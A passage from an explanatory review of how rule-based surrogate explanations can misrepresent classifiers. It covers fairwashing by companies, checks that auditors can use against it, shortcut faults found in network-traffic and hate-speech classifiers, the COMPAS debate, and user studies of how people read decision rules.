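| Reoffending | Race | 0.17 | 0.080 | 74.8% |

The reoffending list gives the wrong decision for a quarter of the people, so a careful auditor would probably reject it. The income list is more worrying. When the researchers used a tool to rank features by influence, gender came second in the income model and last in the list.

*Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* repeated the experiment with four data sets, four kinds of model and several definitions of unfairness. The surrogates were rule lists, decision trees and logistic regressions, which are weighted scorecards. Logistic regressions that showed at most half of the model's unfairness had a fidelity above 92% for income, 96% for a bank's marketing calls, 90% for credit card defaults and 81% for reoffending. The credit card result means little, because the original models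 for that data set had an unfairness of only 0.01 to 0.04.

In the larger study, the misleading surrogates looked about as faithful and as fair on people whose data had not been used to build them, and an auditor running this test would have missed most of them. Aïvodji and colleagues had noticed a slight fall in fidelity in the same kind of test in 2019. Many surrogates in the larger study also stayed faithful when the model was replaced. One built to make a neural network look fairer agreed with it on 95% of people, and with three other kinds of model on 93% to 95%. A company could therefore update its classifier and keep the same misleading explanation.

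### An illustration with a content filter

These experiments concern decisions about people, but the same trick would work for a content filter. In an invented example, a filter screens 10,000 posts, 1,000 in dialect A and 9,000 in dialect B. It flags threats (20 posts in A and 140 in B), insults (40 posts, all in B) and a harmless slang phrase (40 posts, all in A). Three rules would describe the filter perfectly, but the company says that readers can only cope with two.

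| | Flagged in A | Flagged in B | Apparent gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The filter itself | 6.0% | 2.0% | 4.0 points | |
| Rules for threats and slang | 6.0% | 1.6% | 4.4 points | 99.6% |
| Rules for threats and insults | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0 points | 99.6% |

Both pairs of rules disagree with the filter on 40 posts. The company can publish the rules for threats and insults, truthfully report 99.6% fidelity, and give the impression that the filter treats both dialects equally. Hiding the unfairness lowers fidelity so little because only a small share of the posts are in dialect A and the filter flags few posts overall.

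### Checking each group separately

Measuring fidelity separately for each dialect would raise suspicion here. The rules for threats and insults agree with the filter on every post in dialect B but on only 96% of posts in dialect A, where they miss 40 of the filter's 60 flags.

*Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a test called FRAUD-Detect. For each of two groups, the test tabulates how often the surrogate agrees and disagrees with the model on favourable and unfavourable decisions, then measures how much the two tables differ. The difference was much larger for deliberately misleading surrogates than for honest ones. The test needs only the model's and the surrogate's decisions, so an auditor without access to the model can use it if the people affected share the decisions they received.

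The same paper examines whether an honest surrogate can avoid hiding unfairness. Suppose the filter flags a share b of one group's posts. If the rules reproduce a share T of those flags and wrongly flag a share F of the other posts, they flag T × b + F × (1 − b) of the group's posts in total. If T and F are the same for both groups, the gap between the groups is

apparent gap = (T − F) × true gap

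With T at 80% and F at 0.4%, a true gap of 4 points appears as 3.2. Any imperfect surrogate of this kind understates the gap, even if nobody intended it to. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that nobody can eliminate fairwashing completely while the model is unfair. A surrogate with different error rates for the two groups can also overstate the gap, as the rules for threats and slang do, but the proof excludes this case by assumption because a company would have no reason to publish such rules.

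A company that knows about FRAUD-Detect could look for a surrogate that passes it. When the researchers tried this, the surrogates that passed still showed gaps of more than 10 percentage points, so the company could no longer look fair. This is encouraging for models with large gaps, but it doesn't show that the test would protect users of a filter whose true gap is 4 points.

### Measuring the range of equally faithful rules

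An auditor can measure how much equally faithful surrogates differ, rather than judging only one. A collection of models that perform almost equally well is usually called a Rashomon set. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* proposes finding the smallest and largest unfairness among all surrogates above a given level of fidelity. In the dialect example, the range at 99.6% fidelity would run from 0 to at least 4.4 points, so a published surrogate with a gap of 0 would not show that the filter has no gap. If every faithful surrogate had a gap close to the filter's, a company could not hide the gap by choosing among them.

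The range was wider for the income data than for the reoffending data, which fits the finding that income models were easier to fairwash. According to *Falling Trees* (2026), algorithms can now find Rashomon sets of sparse decision trees, rule lists and rule sets, so auditors of small rule summaries need not rely on the company to reveal the alternatives.

The range is also worth reporting when everybody is honest, because an algorithm may return the flattering rules first. If auditors can query the filter and know which posts belong to which dialect, they can measure the gap without a surrogate by counting the filter's own flags for each dialect. Rules are useful afterwards for finding out that the slang phrase is the cause.

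### Choosing explanations for single decisions

A company has even more freedom to mislead when it explains one decision at a time. Aïvodji and colleagues also ran LaundryML for 2,634 women whom the income model had rejected. For each woman, it found a rule list that also rejected her but showed no unfairness among people with similar records.

Hinns and colleagues studied explanations of the form "the decision would have been different if...". In their example, a bank rejects a woman's loan application. It could truthfully tell her that she would have been accepted with a higher income and two more years of work, or that she would have been accepted as a man. The bank says it prefers explanations that change fewer features, but it gives her the first explanation even though the second changes fewer. Similarly, a filter's operator could tell a user to remove an insult from a post when removing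 a slang phrase would also have been enough.

They then simulated an auditor who had the company's code and its stated criterion for choosing explanations. The company secretly avoided any explanation that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. When the criterion was to change as few features as possible, the auditor found no discrepancies in the first 10 cases and only 8 in the first 100. When the criterion was the distance between the original and the changed record, the auditor needed only 10 cases to detect the cheating, because this measure produces fewer ties between explanations for the company to choose from. An auditor should therefore insist on a criterion that rarely produces ties.

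Metrics for comparing explanations may help too. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested one such metric, AXE, on a known attack that makes a discriminatory model appear to rely on harmless features. AXE always scored the correct explanation above the manipulated ones.

### Comparing the audit interface with another source

All of these checks assume that the auditor sees the real classifier's decisions, but regulators often get decisions through an audit interface that the company runs. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that an auditor cannot detect cheating from this source alone. A company that knows the auditor's queries and the fairness test can replace its system's failing answers with any set that would pass. If no such set exists, the test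 fails every company. Passing therefore never proves that the system people use is fair, however many queries the auditor sends.

Rule summaries have the same weakness. A company could run its published rules instead of its classifier behind the audit interface, and the auditor would measure 100% fidelity.

The remedy is to compare the interface with a source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. But the two sources may record different things. For instance, a recruitment company's audit interface might list applicants' gender while its public website takes only names. The auditor then has to guess gender from names, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues use a method that is right 94.2% of the time. At that error rate, even an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, so the auditor should become suspicious only at 13 or more.

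In one simulation, a company's real model gave women a favourable result at only 24% of the rate for men, against a required 80%. The company's audit interface changed about a third of the women's unfavourable results, which was enough to pass the fairness test. The auditor set aside 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, which gave it a 70% chance of catching the manipulation and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest company. The auditor must estimate the name method's error rate independently, because the manipulation will look like ordinary noise if the company can persuade the auditor that a third of comparisons normally fail.

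Comparisons should be simpler for a text filter, because the auditor can send the same message through the audit interface and an ordinary account. If both are supposed to use the same version and settings, and the filter always gives the same message the same result, a single mismatch shows that something is wrong, though it may be an accident. The test works only if the company can't recognise the auditor's accounts. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention that researchers found such discrepancies between TikTok's official data interface and its public one during the 2024 European elections.

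Adding sources helps only if they are trustworthy. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) found that when several auditors pool their results, a single dishonest one can make a language model appear fair. Each false report looks normal by itself, and the dishonesty is detectable only in how the reports change from round to round.

A company can also answer honestly during the audit and change its model later. *Fairness Auditing* (Verma, Manisha and Gujar, 2026) calculates how much unfairness the company could add without contradicting any answer the auditor has seen. Suppose the model gives favourable decisions to 700 of the 1,000 people in one group and 600 of the 1,000 in another. The company could widen this gap by reversing the 300 unfavourable decisions in the first group and the 600 favourable ones in the second. If the auditor has checked 500 of these 900 decisions, the company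 can still reverse the other 400, which widens the gap by 40 percentage points. This is a worst case because it assumes the company can change each decision separately. The increases were smaller in experiments with ordinary models. Continuing to compare sources after the audit would help catch such a change.

Access to a model's internals can make some kinds of cheating easier to detect. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated developers who answered some queries with the model's response to a different input. They trained small networks to spot the false answers, and varied the networks' size, the number of queries and the level of access to the model. Access to the hidden layers helped most, especially the layers closest to the input, which presumably retain more detail about what the model received. For measuring a fairness gap, more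 queries and larger networks mattered more than access. The audited models were small classifiers, and the activations came from the real model, whereas a developer who ran a different model for the audit could supply activations that matched every query.

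## Case reports from security, criminal justice and content moderation

A classifier built for real use has no planted rule to check the extracted rule against. The nearest substitute is to change the inputs in a way that should change the verdicts if the extracted rule is true, and see whether they do change. The fullest reports of such tests come from network security, where Jacobs and colleagues used Trustee in 2022 to examine seven published models.

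### The VPN classifier

A virtual private network (VPN) carries internet traffic inside an encrypted connection. In 2017, researchers reported a neural network that distinguished VPN traffic from other traffic with almost no errors, using 784 bytes from each recorded session. Trustee extracted a decision tree with three tests that classified every test case as the network did. The tree first tests byte 49. Most sessions with a value of 17 or less are VPN sessions, and most with a higher value are not. The tree uses bytes 43 and 47 to classify the exceptions.

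These bytes have nothing to do with whether a session uses a VPN. Jacobs and colleagues found that the non-VPN recordings all included an Ethernet header, which holds local network addresses, while about 90% of the VPN recordings had none. The missing header shifted the position of every later byte. Byte 49 was therefore the transport protocol code, either 6 or 17, in VPN recordings without the header, but part of a computer's hardware address in non-VPN recordings, where it could be almost any value. The tree needed exceptions partly because two of the computers had a value of 17 or less there.

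To test whether the tree reflected how the network worked, the researchers then overwrote bytes 43, 47 and 49 in the VPN sessions with values typical of other traffic. If the tree was accurate, the network should have misclassified every one of these sessions. The network performed as well as before, and its F1 score fell only when the researchers altered much longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered | Network's F1 |
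|---|---|
| None | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

After the three-byte change, the network's average recall for the two classes was 95.6%. If both classes count equally in that average, the network still recognised at least 91% of the altered VPN sessions. The tree would have recognised none of them, so its fidelity to the network on those sessions was at most 9%, compared with 100% on the original data.

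The tree correctly exposed a shortcut in the file format but misrepresented how it worked. Many bytes carried the same accidental information, and a tree learner uses only as many as it needs to separate the verdicts. A developer who took the tree literally might have blanked out three bytes and left the shortcut in place. Giving all the recordings the same format would have removed the cause.

The fall to 0.398 may overstate how much the network relied on the first 128 bytes. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut in Generalization*, set the internet addresses in one data set to zero and tested two newer traffic models. F1 fell by 11 to 13 points when they changed only the test data, but hardly at all when they made the same change to the training data too. Evidently, some of the loss in such tests comes from giving a model inputs unlike its training data. This doesn't support the three-byte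 explanation, because altering those bytes caused no loss.

### The Heartbleed detector

Heartbleed is a security flaw, disclosed in 2014, that lets an attacker trick a server into sending back data from its memory. Jacobs and colleagues examined a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, trained to recognise Heartbleed and twelve other attacks in a public data set from 2017. The top three branches of Trustee's full tree, the one with 899 nodes mentioned earlier, began with a test of the largest packet the server had sent. That test alone separated all the Heartbleed attacks from everything else.

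Large replies are a real symptom of Heartbleed, so the rule made some sense, but a single feature rarely identifies an attack perfectly. The researchers removed this feature and found that another, the total time between the server's packets, worked almost as well. They then looked at the raw recordings and saw that the attacker had never closed the connection between attacks, which produced extreme values for both features.

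To test whether this mattered, they generated 1,000 new attacks with the same tool but closed the connection after each one. The random forest missed all 1,000.

The tree's top rule would probably have caught the new attacks, because they used the same packet sizes as the old ones. So this rule was also a poor description of the classifier, although it led the researchers to a serious fault. The tree made them suspicious enough to read the recordings, which they might never have done otherwise, and there they found the open connections.

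### Rules that predicted the failure

In two other cases, the classifier failed in the way the tree implied. nPrintML, a system that represents network traffic as 4,480 single-bit features, achieved an F1 of 0.999 on the same 2017 data. Trustee's tree relied heavily on the "time to live" field, a counter whose starting value depends on a computer's operating system. The data set's creators had run most of the attacks from one type of computer outside the network and generated the harmless traffic inside it.

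The tree also recognised port scans, in which an attacker looks for ways into a computer, by their lack of a second packet. Jacobs and colleagues then tested the model on traffic from their university's campus network. Most port scans there had a second packet, and the model found only 14% of them. It also missed all 1,344 denial-of-service flows.

Kitsune, the other system, gives network traffic an anomaly score. Its tree relied mainly on the number of packets sent in a given time. When the researchers spread an attack's packets over a longer period, the attack's scores fell to levels normal for harmless traffic.

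| Classifier | Main feature in the tree | Change to the traffic | Result | Did the tree predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | Bytes 43, 47 and 49 | Altered those bytes | No loss of accuracy | No |
| Heartbleed | Largest packet from the server | Closed connections, kept packet sizes | Missed all new attacks | No |
| nPrintML, port scans | No second packet | Used scans that mostly had one | Found 14% | Yes |
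| Kitsune | Packets in a given time | Spread the packets out | Scores fell to normal levels | Yes |

All four trees helped the researchers find a real fault, but only two correctly predicted how the classifier would respond to the change. The fidelity scores did not indicate this problem, since all four were at least 0.99 before pruning.

### What one fault proves

Jacobs and colleagues conclude from this work that one confirmed fault is enough to prove that a model can't be trusted, but failing to find any doesn't prove that it can be.

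The 1,000 missed attacks refute the claim that the random forest detects Heartbleed, even if the tree is inaccurate, because the researchers used the tree only to decide what to test.

The second half follows because an extracted tree covers only the available predicates and data, and a pruned one covers only the largest branches. Even a direct test can give false reassurance. An auditor who altered bytes 43, 47 and 49 and saw no change might have concluded that the VPN classifier didn't rely on file format at all.

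"Can't be trusted" is too strong for most safety filters. Jacobs and colleagues define trust as being comfortable handing control to a model, and by that standard a single serious fault may well disqualify a model. But every filter makes mistakes, and a company with other safeguards might reasonably keep using a faulty one while repairing it. The researchers also point out that Kitsune may still detect other attacks if its training data are realistic.

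The method also depends on an expert who can recognise a suspicious rule. A very small tree may indicate a shortcut, but Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that it may also mean the task is easy. Their case reports don't show how often an expert investigates a suspicious rule and finds nothing wrong.

In a later editorial, *When Something Looks Too Good To Be True, It Usually Is!*, Willinger, Ferreira and colleagues examined nine models from eight papers. They judged none of them credible and traced every problem to the training data. Their findings are a good reason to be suspicious of near-perfect scores, but can't be used to estimate what share of classifiers have such faults, because seven of the nine models were the original Trustee cases and they describe their search for papers as informal.

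### Detectors that no small tree could imitate

In *Evaluating The Explainability of ... Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Kumar and Thing (2024) applied Trustee to Kitsune and three other detectors. They measured fidelity by R-squared, which is 1 when the tree reproduces the detector's scores exactly, 0 when it does no better than always predicting the average score, and negative when it does worse. The table gives their results for the attack used in the earlier Kitsune study.

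| Detector | Full tree | Pruned to ten branches |
|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.786 | 0.721 |
| ENIDrift | 0.715 | about 0 |
| HELAD | 0 | 0 |
| HorusEye | −1.365 | about 0 |

The full tree distilled from Kitsune had 133,377 nodes. Jacobs and colleagues had reported a fidelity of 0.99 for the same detector, and 0.94 after pruning their tree to three branches. They used a balanced subset of the traffic, which may explain part of the difference.

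The HorusEye tree still showed specific features, mostly packet sizes, as the basis of its decisions. A reader who saw the tree without its fidelity score could easily believe it. Kumar and Thing also compared the trees with SHAP, and the two methods often identified different features as important. For Kitsune, between 10% and 60% of the tree's features were also among SHAP's top features, depending on the part of the data they used.

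Spreading out the attack's packets was more informative about HorusEye and HELAD, for which the trees were useless. HorusEye's scores fell, though less than Kitsune's, and HELAD's barely changed. Results for ENIDrift were unclear. The test required no rules from HorusEye or HELAD, only the suspicion that packet rate might matter, which the Kitsune case had already raised.

### Newer traffic models

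Researchers have since pretrained larger traffic models on large amounts of unlabelled traffic, much as developers pretrain language models on text. These models use the same kinds of shortcuts. In *netFound*, Beltiukov, Guo and colleagues (2023) corrected the Heartbleed data by separating the attacks, as the Trustee study had proposed. The models ET-BERT, YaTC and Pcap-Encoder had an F1 of about 99.99% on the original data and almost exactly 0 on the corrected data.

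The researchers' own model, netFound, scored 99.98% on both versions. This is encouraging, but some of its designers had also worked on Trustee and knew about the fault in advance. On a second data set, the researchers removed a timestamp field that gave away the answer. ET-BERT's score fell from 99.8% to 32.8%, and Pcap-Encoder's from 97.2% to 87.0%. netFound scored 65.4% both times, so it did not rely on this shortcut either, but Pcap-Encoder still scored higher than netFound after the field was removed.

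A corrected data set can be used to test any later model for the same fault without extracting rules from each one. Similarly, *SoK* (2025), a study of encrypted-traffic classifiers, randomised features likely to leak the answer or encourage overfitting. Average accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.59 for ET-BERT and from 0.93 to 0.68 for YaTC.

Without using a tree, Yu and colleagues looked for a different shortcut, recognising particular computers. They divided the data so that traffic started by the same computer never appeared in both the training data and the test data. On the VPN data set, F1 fell from 78.3% to 23.2% for YaTC and from 72.6% to 23.6% for another model, NetMamba.

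Their other results suggest that the problem with the three bytes is common. They ranked the features of another data set with four methods, three times each. The sender's internet address was among the top five features in 11 of the 12 rankings, and the recipient's in 8. When they removed the sender's address and retrained the classifier, F1 fell by 22.4 points. Removing the recipient's address caused no loss, presumably because other features carried the same information. A feature can therefore be an excellent predictor, and a natural choice for a tree, even if the classifier performs just as well without it.

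Auditors can also look for shortcuts before a classifier exists. *Bias in the Shadows* (2026) introduces BiasSeeker, which searches raw traffic for suspicious correlations with the labels, and reports tests of it on 19 public data sets. This search finds correlations that a classifier could exploit, but auditors still have to test whether a particular classifier exploits them.

### The COMPAS risk score

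COMPAS is a commercial tool that courts in the United States use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its exact formula is secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an investigation based on the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. (The Florida records in the fairwashing experiments come from this investigation.)

ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with defendants' later records and found that, among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. In a separate analysis, ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple formula that included race, age group, sex and criminal record. According to this formula, Black defendants were 45% more likely than otherwise similar white defendants to get a higher score.

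The second part, a surrogate, seemed to show that race itself raised COMPAS scores. Rudin, Wang and Coker disputed this in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* (2020). They partially reconstructed COMPAS and found that its scores seemed to vary nonlinearly with age, although its developer had described the relationship as linear. After subtracting this age effect, they concluded that COMPAS does not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history.

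A surrogate with broad age ranges can attribute an effect of age to race, as an invented example shows. ProPublica's formula used three age ranges, one of which was 25 to 45. Suppose a secret score gives 8 points to people aged 26 and 4 points to people aged 40, and does not use race. In racial group A, 80% of the people in this age range are 26 and 20% are 40. In group B, the proportions are reversed. The average score is then 7.2 for group A and 4.8 for group B. A formula that contains only the age range and the racial group has to attribute the whole 2.4-point difference to race.

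Rudin and her coauthors showed that ProPublica's account was not the only one that fitted the data, but they didn't show that it was false. They didn't have all the information that COMPAS uses, and neither they nor ProPublica could send it invented defendants to see how the score changed. Their argument doesn't affect the comparison of error rates, which required neither a surrogate nor knowledge of the formula, though people still disagree about whether unequal error rates make a score unfair. Rudin also uses the case in a more general argument against surrogates, which a later section covers.

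### Gender and occupation in BERT

Researchers can query a language model as often as they like, so they can avoid some of the difficulties with COMPAS. Ozaki and colleagues extracted their "he" or "she" trees from two versions of BERT and two of a related model, RoBERTa. Each sentence had a blank followed by "was born", a time period, a place and an occupation. A typical sentence described a singer born in Africa after 1970.

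Occupation mattered more than period or place. The rule "if nurse, then she" made up half of the most frequent rules the researchers counted, and rules linking industrialists, footballers and boxers to "he" made up another 46%. The results agreed with those of an earlier study that used a different extraction algorithm on the same models, so the rules are less likely to be an artefact of one method.

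These percentages don't measure how strongly each model associates an occupation with a gender. A tree learner might test for "nurse" first because it separates the remaining sentences well, then reach its limit on tests before testing for "dancer". Each occupation appears in 45 sentences (five periods times nine places), so it would be more informative to report how many of the 45 each model completes with "she".

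The guarantee for the trees also applies only to sentences of this form. It does not cover a sentence such as "The nurse said that ___ was late", which a model might complete differently. An auditor could use the rules to decide which occupations to test in ordinary text, but not to certify how the model treats those occupations in such text.

### Outside audits of moderation services

Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon sell or give away access to classifiers that detect hate speech. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) audited five of these services between March and August 2024, using more than five million queries. The table gives some of the results. The first column covers a dataset of mostly explicit posts, and the second covers a dataset of implicit hate speech, much of it written by a language model.

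| Service | Harmless explicit-set posts flagged | Hateful implicit-set posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 44% | 52% |
| Google Natural Language | 77% | 36% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 61% | 64% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 41% | 33% |
| Perspective (Jigsaw, part of Google's parent company) | 42% | 75% |

The 33% figure for OpenAI is doubtful because the service's published accuracy on this set, where half the posts are hateful, would imply that it missed about 54%.

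A rule summary could easily have hidden these faults. Perspective flagged about 25% of the hateful posts in the implicit set and 1% of the harmless ones, or 13% of all posts. The rule "never flag" would therefore have a fidelity of 87%, matching Perspective's decisions on 87% of posts, without showing that Perspective missed most of the hateful ones. A better rule set might describe the flagged 13% accurately and still not reveal the misses. To find those, the auditors needed posts with correct labels, which rule extraction doesn't use.

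Google's service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful, so at least 185 of its flags were wrong. The rule "if the post mentions Jewish people, then flag" would agree with the service on nearly all of these posts, but other words in the posts might have caused the flags.

Hartmann and colleagues therefore ran a more targeted test. They took sentences that mentioned a minority group, replaced the group's name with that of a majority group, and compared the two scores. They tested 34 such substitutions across about 35,000 sentence pairs. Most minority groups' names raised the hate score, though often only slightly. The word "gay" had a particularly large effect, averaging 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1.

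An effect on the score can be hard to express as a rule about verdicts. Suppose a service flags posts that score above 0.5, and the word "gay" adds 0.24 to a post's score. A post that would otherwise score 0.30 gets 0.54 and is flagged, but one that would otherwise score 0.10 gets 0.34 and passes. The rule "if the post contains *gay*, then flag" would be wrong about the second post, and a rule set that ignores the word would be wrong about the first. Comparing pairs of posts that differ only in that word reveals the effect in both cases.

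In the same test, Muslim identity words did not considerably raise the scores from Google's service. The auditors had expected them to, because the service had wrongly flagged many posts about Muslims. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have been responsible for the flags, but they consider the discrepancy unexplained. A rule summary that used the predicate "is about Muslims" could have matched the flags well without revealing this discrepancy.

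The auditors also used SHAP to find which words contributed to the services' mistakes. Identity words such as "gay" and "jews" were prominent in harmless posts that the services flagged, while positive words such as "lucky" and "brave" were prominent in hateful posts that they missed. Because of the cost, the auditors ran SHAP only on misclassified posts, so the results don't show whether these words were less influential in posts that the services classified correctly.

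Two of the researchers then read about 2,000 of the mistakes. Neutral statements that mentioned a group made up 27% of Microsoft's false alarms in this sample but only 6% of Perspective's. Other false alarms involved people reclaiming slurs or arguing against hate speech. The two researchers also thought some posts were mislabelled, and judged 13% of Perspective's supposed false alarms and 10% of OpenAI's to be hateful. Labelling errors like these can carry over into any audit that relies on labelled test cases.

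Earlier audits found some of the same problems. Hartmann and colleagues describe HateCheck, a set of short test cases for particular abilities, on which Perspective had trouble with negation, reclaimed slurs and replies to hate speech. In another study, researchers had GPT write 3,309 summaries of popular American television programmes, and OpenAI's filter flagged a substantial share of them. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but the companies may have changed their services since all these tests were run.

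Still, 34 word substitutions leave out many words. The auditors could use extracted rules to find others to test, just as Trustee's tree pointed to bytes that nobody would have thought to alter. Collecting verdicts on 10,000 posts for a rule summary would take less than three hours at one query per second, whereas running SHAP on the two slowest services took two weeks of continuous queries. The auditors could then test each suspicious word by putting it into otherwise identical sentences.

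## Studies of people who use rule summaries

Even a rule summary that closely matches a classifier can be useless to someone who misreads it. Researchers have tested whether readers can use rules or formulas to predict a model's output, notice its mistakes, and decide how far to trust it. Readers who do well at one of these tasks don't necessarily do well at the others.

### Predicting a guard model's verdicts

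Gajcin and colleagues tested GloVE, their method for extracting concept-based rules from a guard model, with 18 people from their own organisation, IBM. One group saw GloVE's rules and the other saw word-based rules from GELPE. Participants then predicted whether the guard would label each of 10 prompts harmful. The prompts came from XSTest, which includes many harmless questions that sound alarming.

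Participants with concept rules were right 60% of the time, and those with word rules 58%. If each group had nine members, that is about 54 correct answers out of 90 compared with 52. The difference is not significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference. Even if all the answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from concept rules being 12 points worse to 16 points better. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% with 80% probability would take about 360 answers per group.

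No group worked without rules, so the experiment can't show whether either kind helped. People can often predict a classifier's output by classifying the input themselves. In *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025), participants who saw no explanation were right about 81% of the time on beer reviews and 71% on news articles, the two tasks they found hardest. Explanations raised these scores, which the researchers could measure only because they had included the unaided group.

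A score of 60% mixes two kinds of error, because the rules may be wrong about the guard or the reader may misapply the rules. GloVE's rules for XSTest had a fidelity of 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for Llama Guard. Someone who applied them perfectly would therefore score about 74% on Granite Guardian and 60% on Llama Guard, so participants who scored 60% on Granite Guardian would have lost about 14 points by misapplying the rules. Comparing each answer with the verdict that follows from the rules would separate the two errors. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants "struggled to comprehend" the explanations.

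Participants rated GloVE's rules higher on every measure of satisfaction, but only the difference in perceived usefulness was significant (p = 0.04). This is weak evidence, since the researchers compared several ratings. With five independent ratings and no real differences, at least one would have a p-value of 0.04 or lower about 18% of the time. If the preference is real, it is slightly worrying, because participants found GloVE's rules more useful but were not detectably better at predicting the guard with them.

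Some researchers use language models instead of people as readers to get larger samples, but the models can't replace tests with people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that they may give much the same answers with or without the explanations, because they rely on prior knowledge of the task.

### Tables, trees and rules

Other experiments tested how well people read rules, without asking whether the rules described a hidden classifier. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared decision tables with binary trees and two kinds of rules. Business students who had never used any of these formats were more accurate, faster and more confident with tables, and preferred them.

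In a decision table of the kind they used, exactly one row applies to each input. The filter from the earlier weapon example would look like this:

| Names a weapon | Asks for instructions | Fiction | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Flag |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| Yes | No | Either | Accept |
| No | Either | Either | Accept |

The exception for fiction is hard to miss in a table. But a table with ten predicates can need up to 1,024 rows, so this advantage probably disappears for more complicated filters.

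The best format also depends on the task. *Visualizing Rule Sets* (2021) describes an experiment in which people simulated investment strategies better with trees than with a hierarchical table. In another experiment, readers were faster and more accurate with unordered rule sets than with rule lists. The optimised rule lists described earlier share this drawback, because a reader must check that the first four rules don't apply before applying the fifth.

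### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied one kind of rule-set complexity at a time. Their rule sets recommended meals or medicines for imaginary aliens, so nobody could answer from prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people online but analysed only 367, excluding most of the others for failing the practice questions. The results therefore describe people who could already read such rules.

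| Change | Extra time per correct answer |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more item in each rule's outcome | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more newly defined concept | About 6 seconds |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) |
| Asking what happens if an input changes, instead of asking for a prediction | 9 to 21 seconds |

Each new concept took readers as much time as five or six extra lines, perhaps partly because they needed every concept to answer but could skip lines that didn't apply. Participants also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when a concept had its own name and definition than when the rules spelled it out each time. A safety team might therefore do better to write "names a gun, a bomb or a knife" inside a rule than to define "weapon content" in a glossary.

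None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy before speed. But participants made more mistakes when asked about a changed input. This is discouraging for auditors, who often want to know what a filter would do if a user reworded a message.

The experiment also left out what is probably the hardest part of reading rules about text, which is deciding whether a description such as "describes violence" fits a message. Readers of GloVE's rules must make that judgment, but participants in the experiment were given the aliens' moods and symptoms, and the concepts had exact definitions.

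Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 people, including students and data-mining experts, 98 questions about small decision trees. Among the trees' structural features, how far down a reader had to go for the answer had the strongest influence on difficulty. In the weapon example, a message takes 1.6 tests on average, because 600 of the 1,000 leave the tree after the first. Every flagged message takes three tests, and so does every message that the fiction exception keeps from being flagged. The exceptions that pruning tends to remove first are therefore the slowest part of the full tree to read.

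Piltaver and colleagues recommend putting common and important cases near the top of a decision tree. An ordinary tree learner chooses tests only by how well they separate the verdicts, so somebody would have to specify which harms are important. Piltaver and colleagues also found that negation mattered more than the size or shape of the tree. People were slower and less accurate at checking negated statements, so "not fiction" may be a poor way to state an exception.

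### Missing a mistake with the formula in view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who can see how a model works are better at catching its mistakes. In four experiments, 3,800 members of the public estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight features, but both versions almost always gave the same predictions.

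In the two experiments that tested this, participants who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. They did not follow the model's predictions more closely than participants who used an eight-feature model with its formula hidden, although doing so would have improved their estimates. Participants who saw the eight-feature formula were the worst at predicting the model's output, worse even than those who saw no formula.

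The researchers then showed everyone a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The New York version of the formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction for this apartment was $700,000 higher than for one of the same size with a single bathroom. In three of the four experiments, people who could see the formula corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't, even though they could see the reason for the mistake.

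The exception was an experiment in which participants estimated every price before they saw the model. In the last experiment, a warning that the apartment was unusual essentially removed the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the formula had distracted people from the apartment.

Content moderators who review posts with a filter's rules on screen might make the same kind of mistake, though nobody in these experiments read rules or judged text. Asking moderators for their own verdict before showing them the rules would be an easy precaution.

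The formula did help the researchers design the unusual apartments. They could see from it that the model overvalued bathrooms, so they could invent a case that exploited this. An auditor could use a rule summary the same way, and Jacobs and colleagues similarly used Trustee's trees to choose tests for network classifiers. Rules may be more useful for inventing test cases than for judging cases as they arrive.

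### Trusting a model because of what the rules omit

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a high-fidelity summary could persuade people to trust a model they would otherwise reject. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should use when it advises judges on bail. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to consider past jail terms and missed court dates. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students wanted.

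The model was a readable rule set, so the researchers showed it directly to some students. They showed each of the others one of three summaries, and asked all the students whether they trusted the model enough to deploy it.

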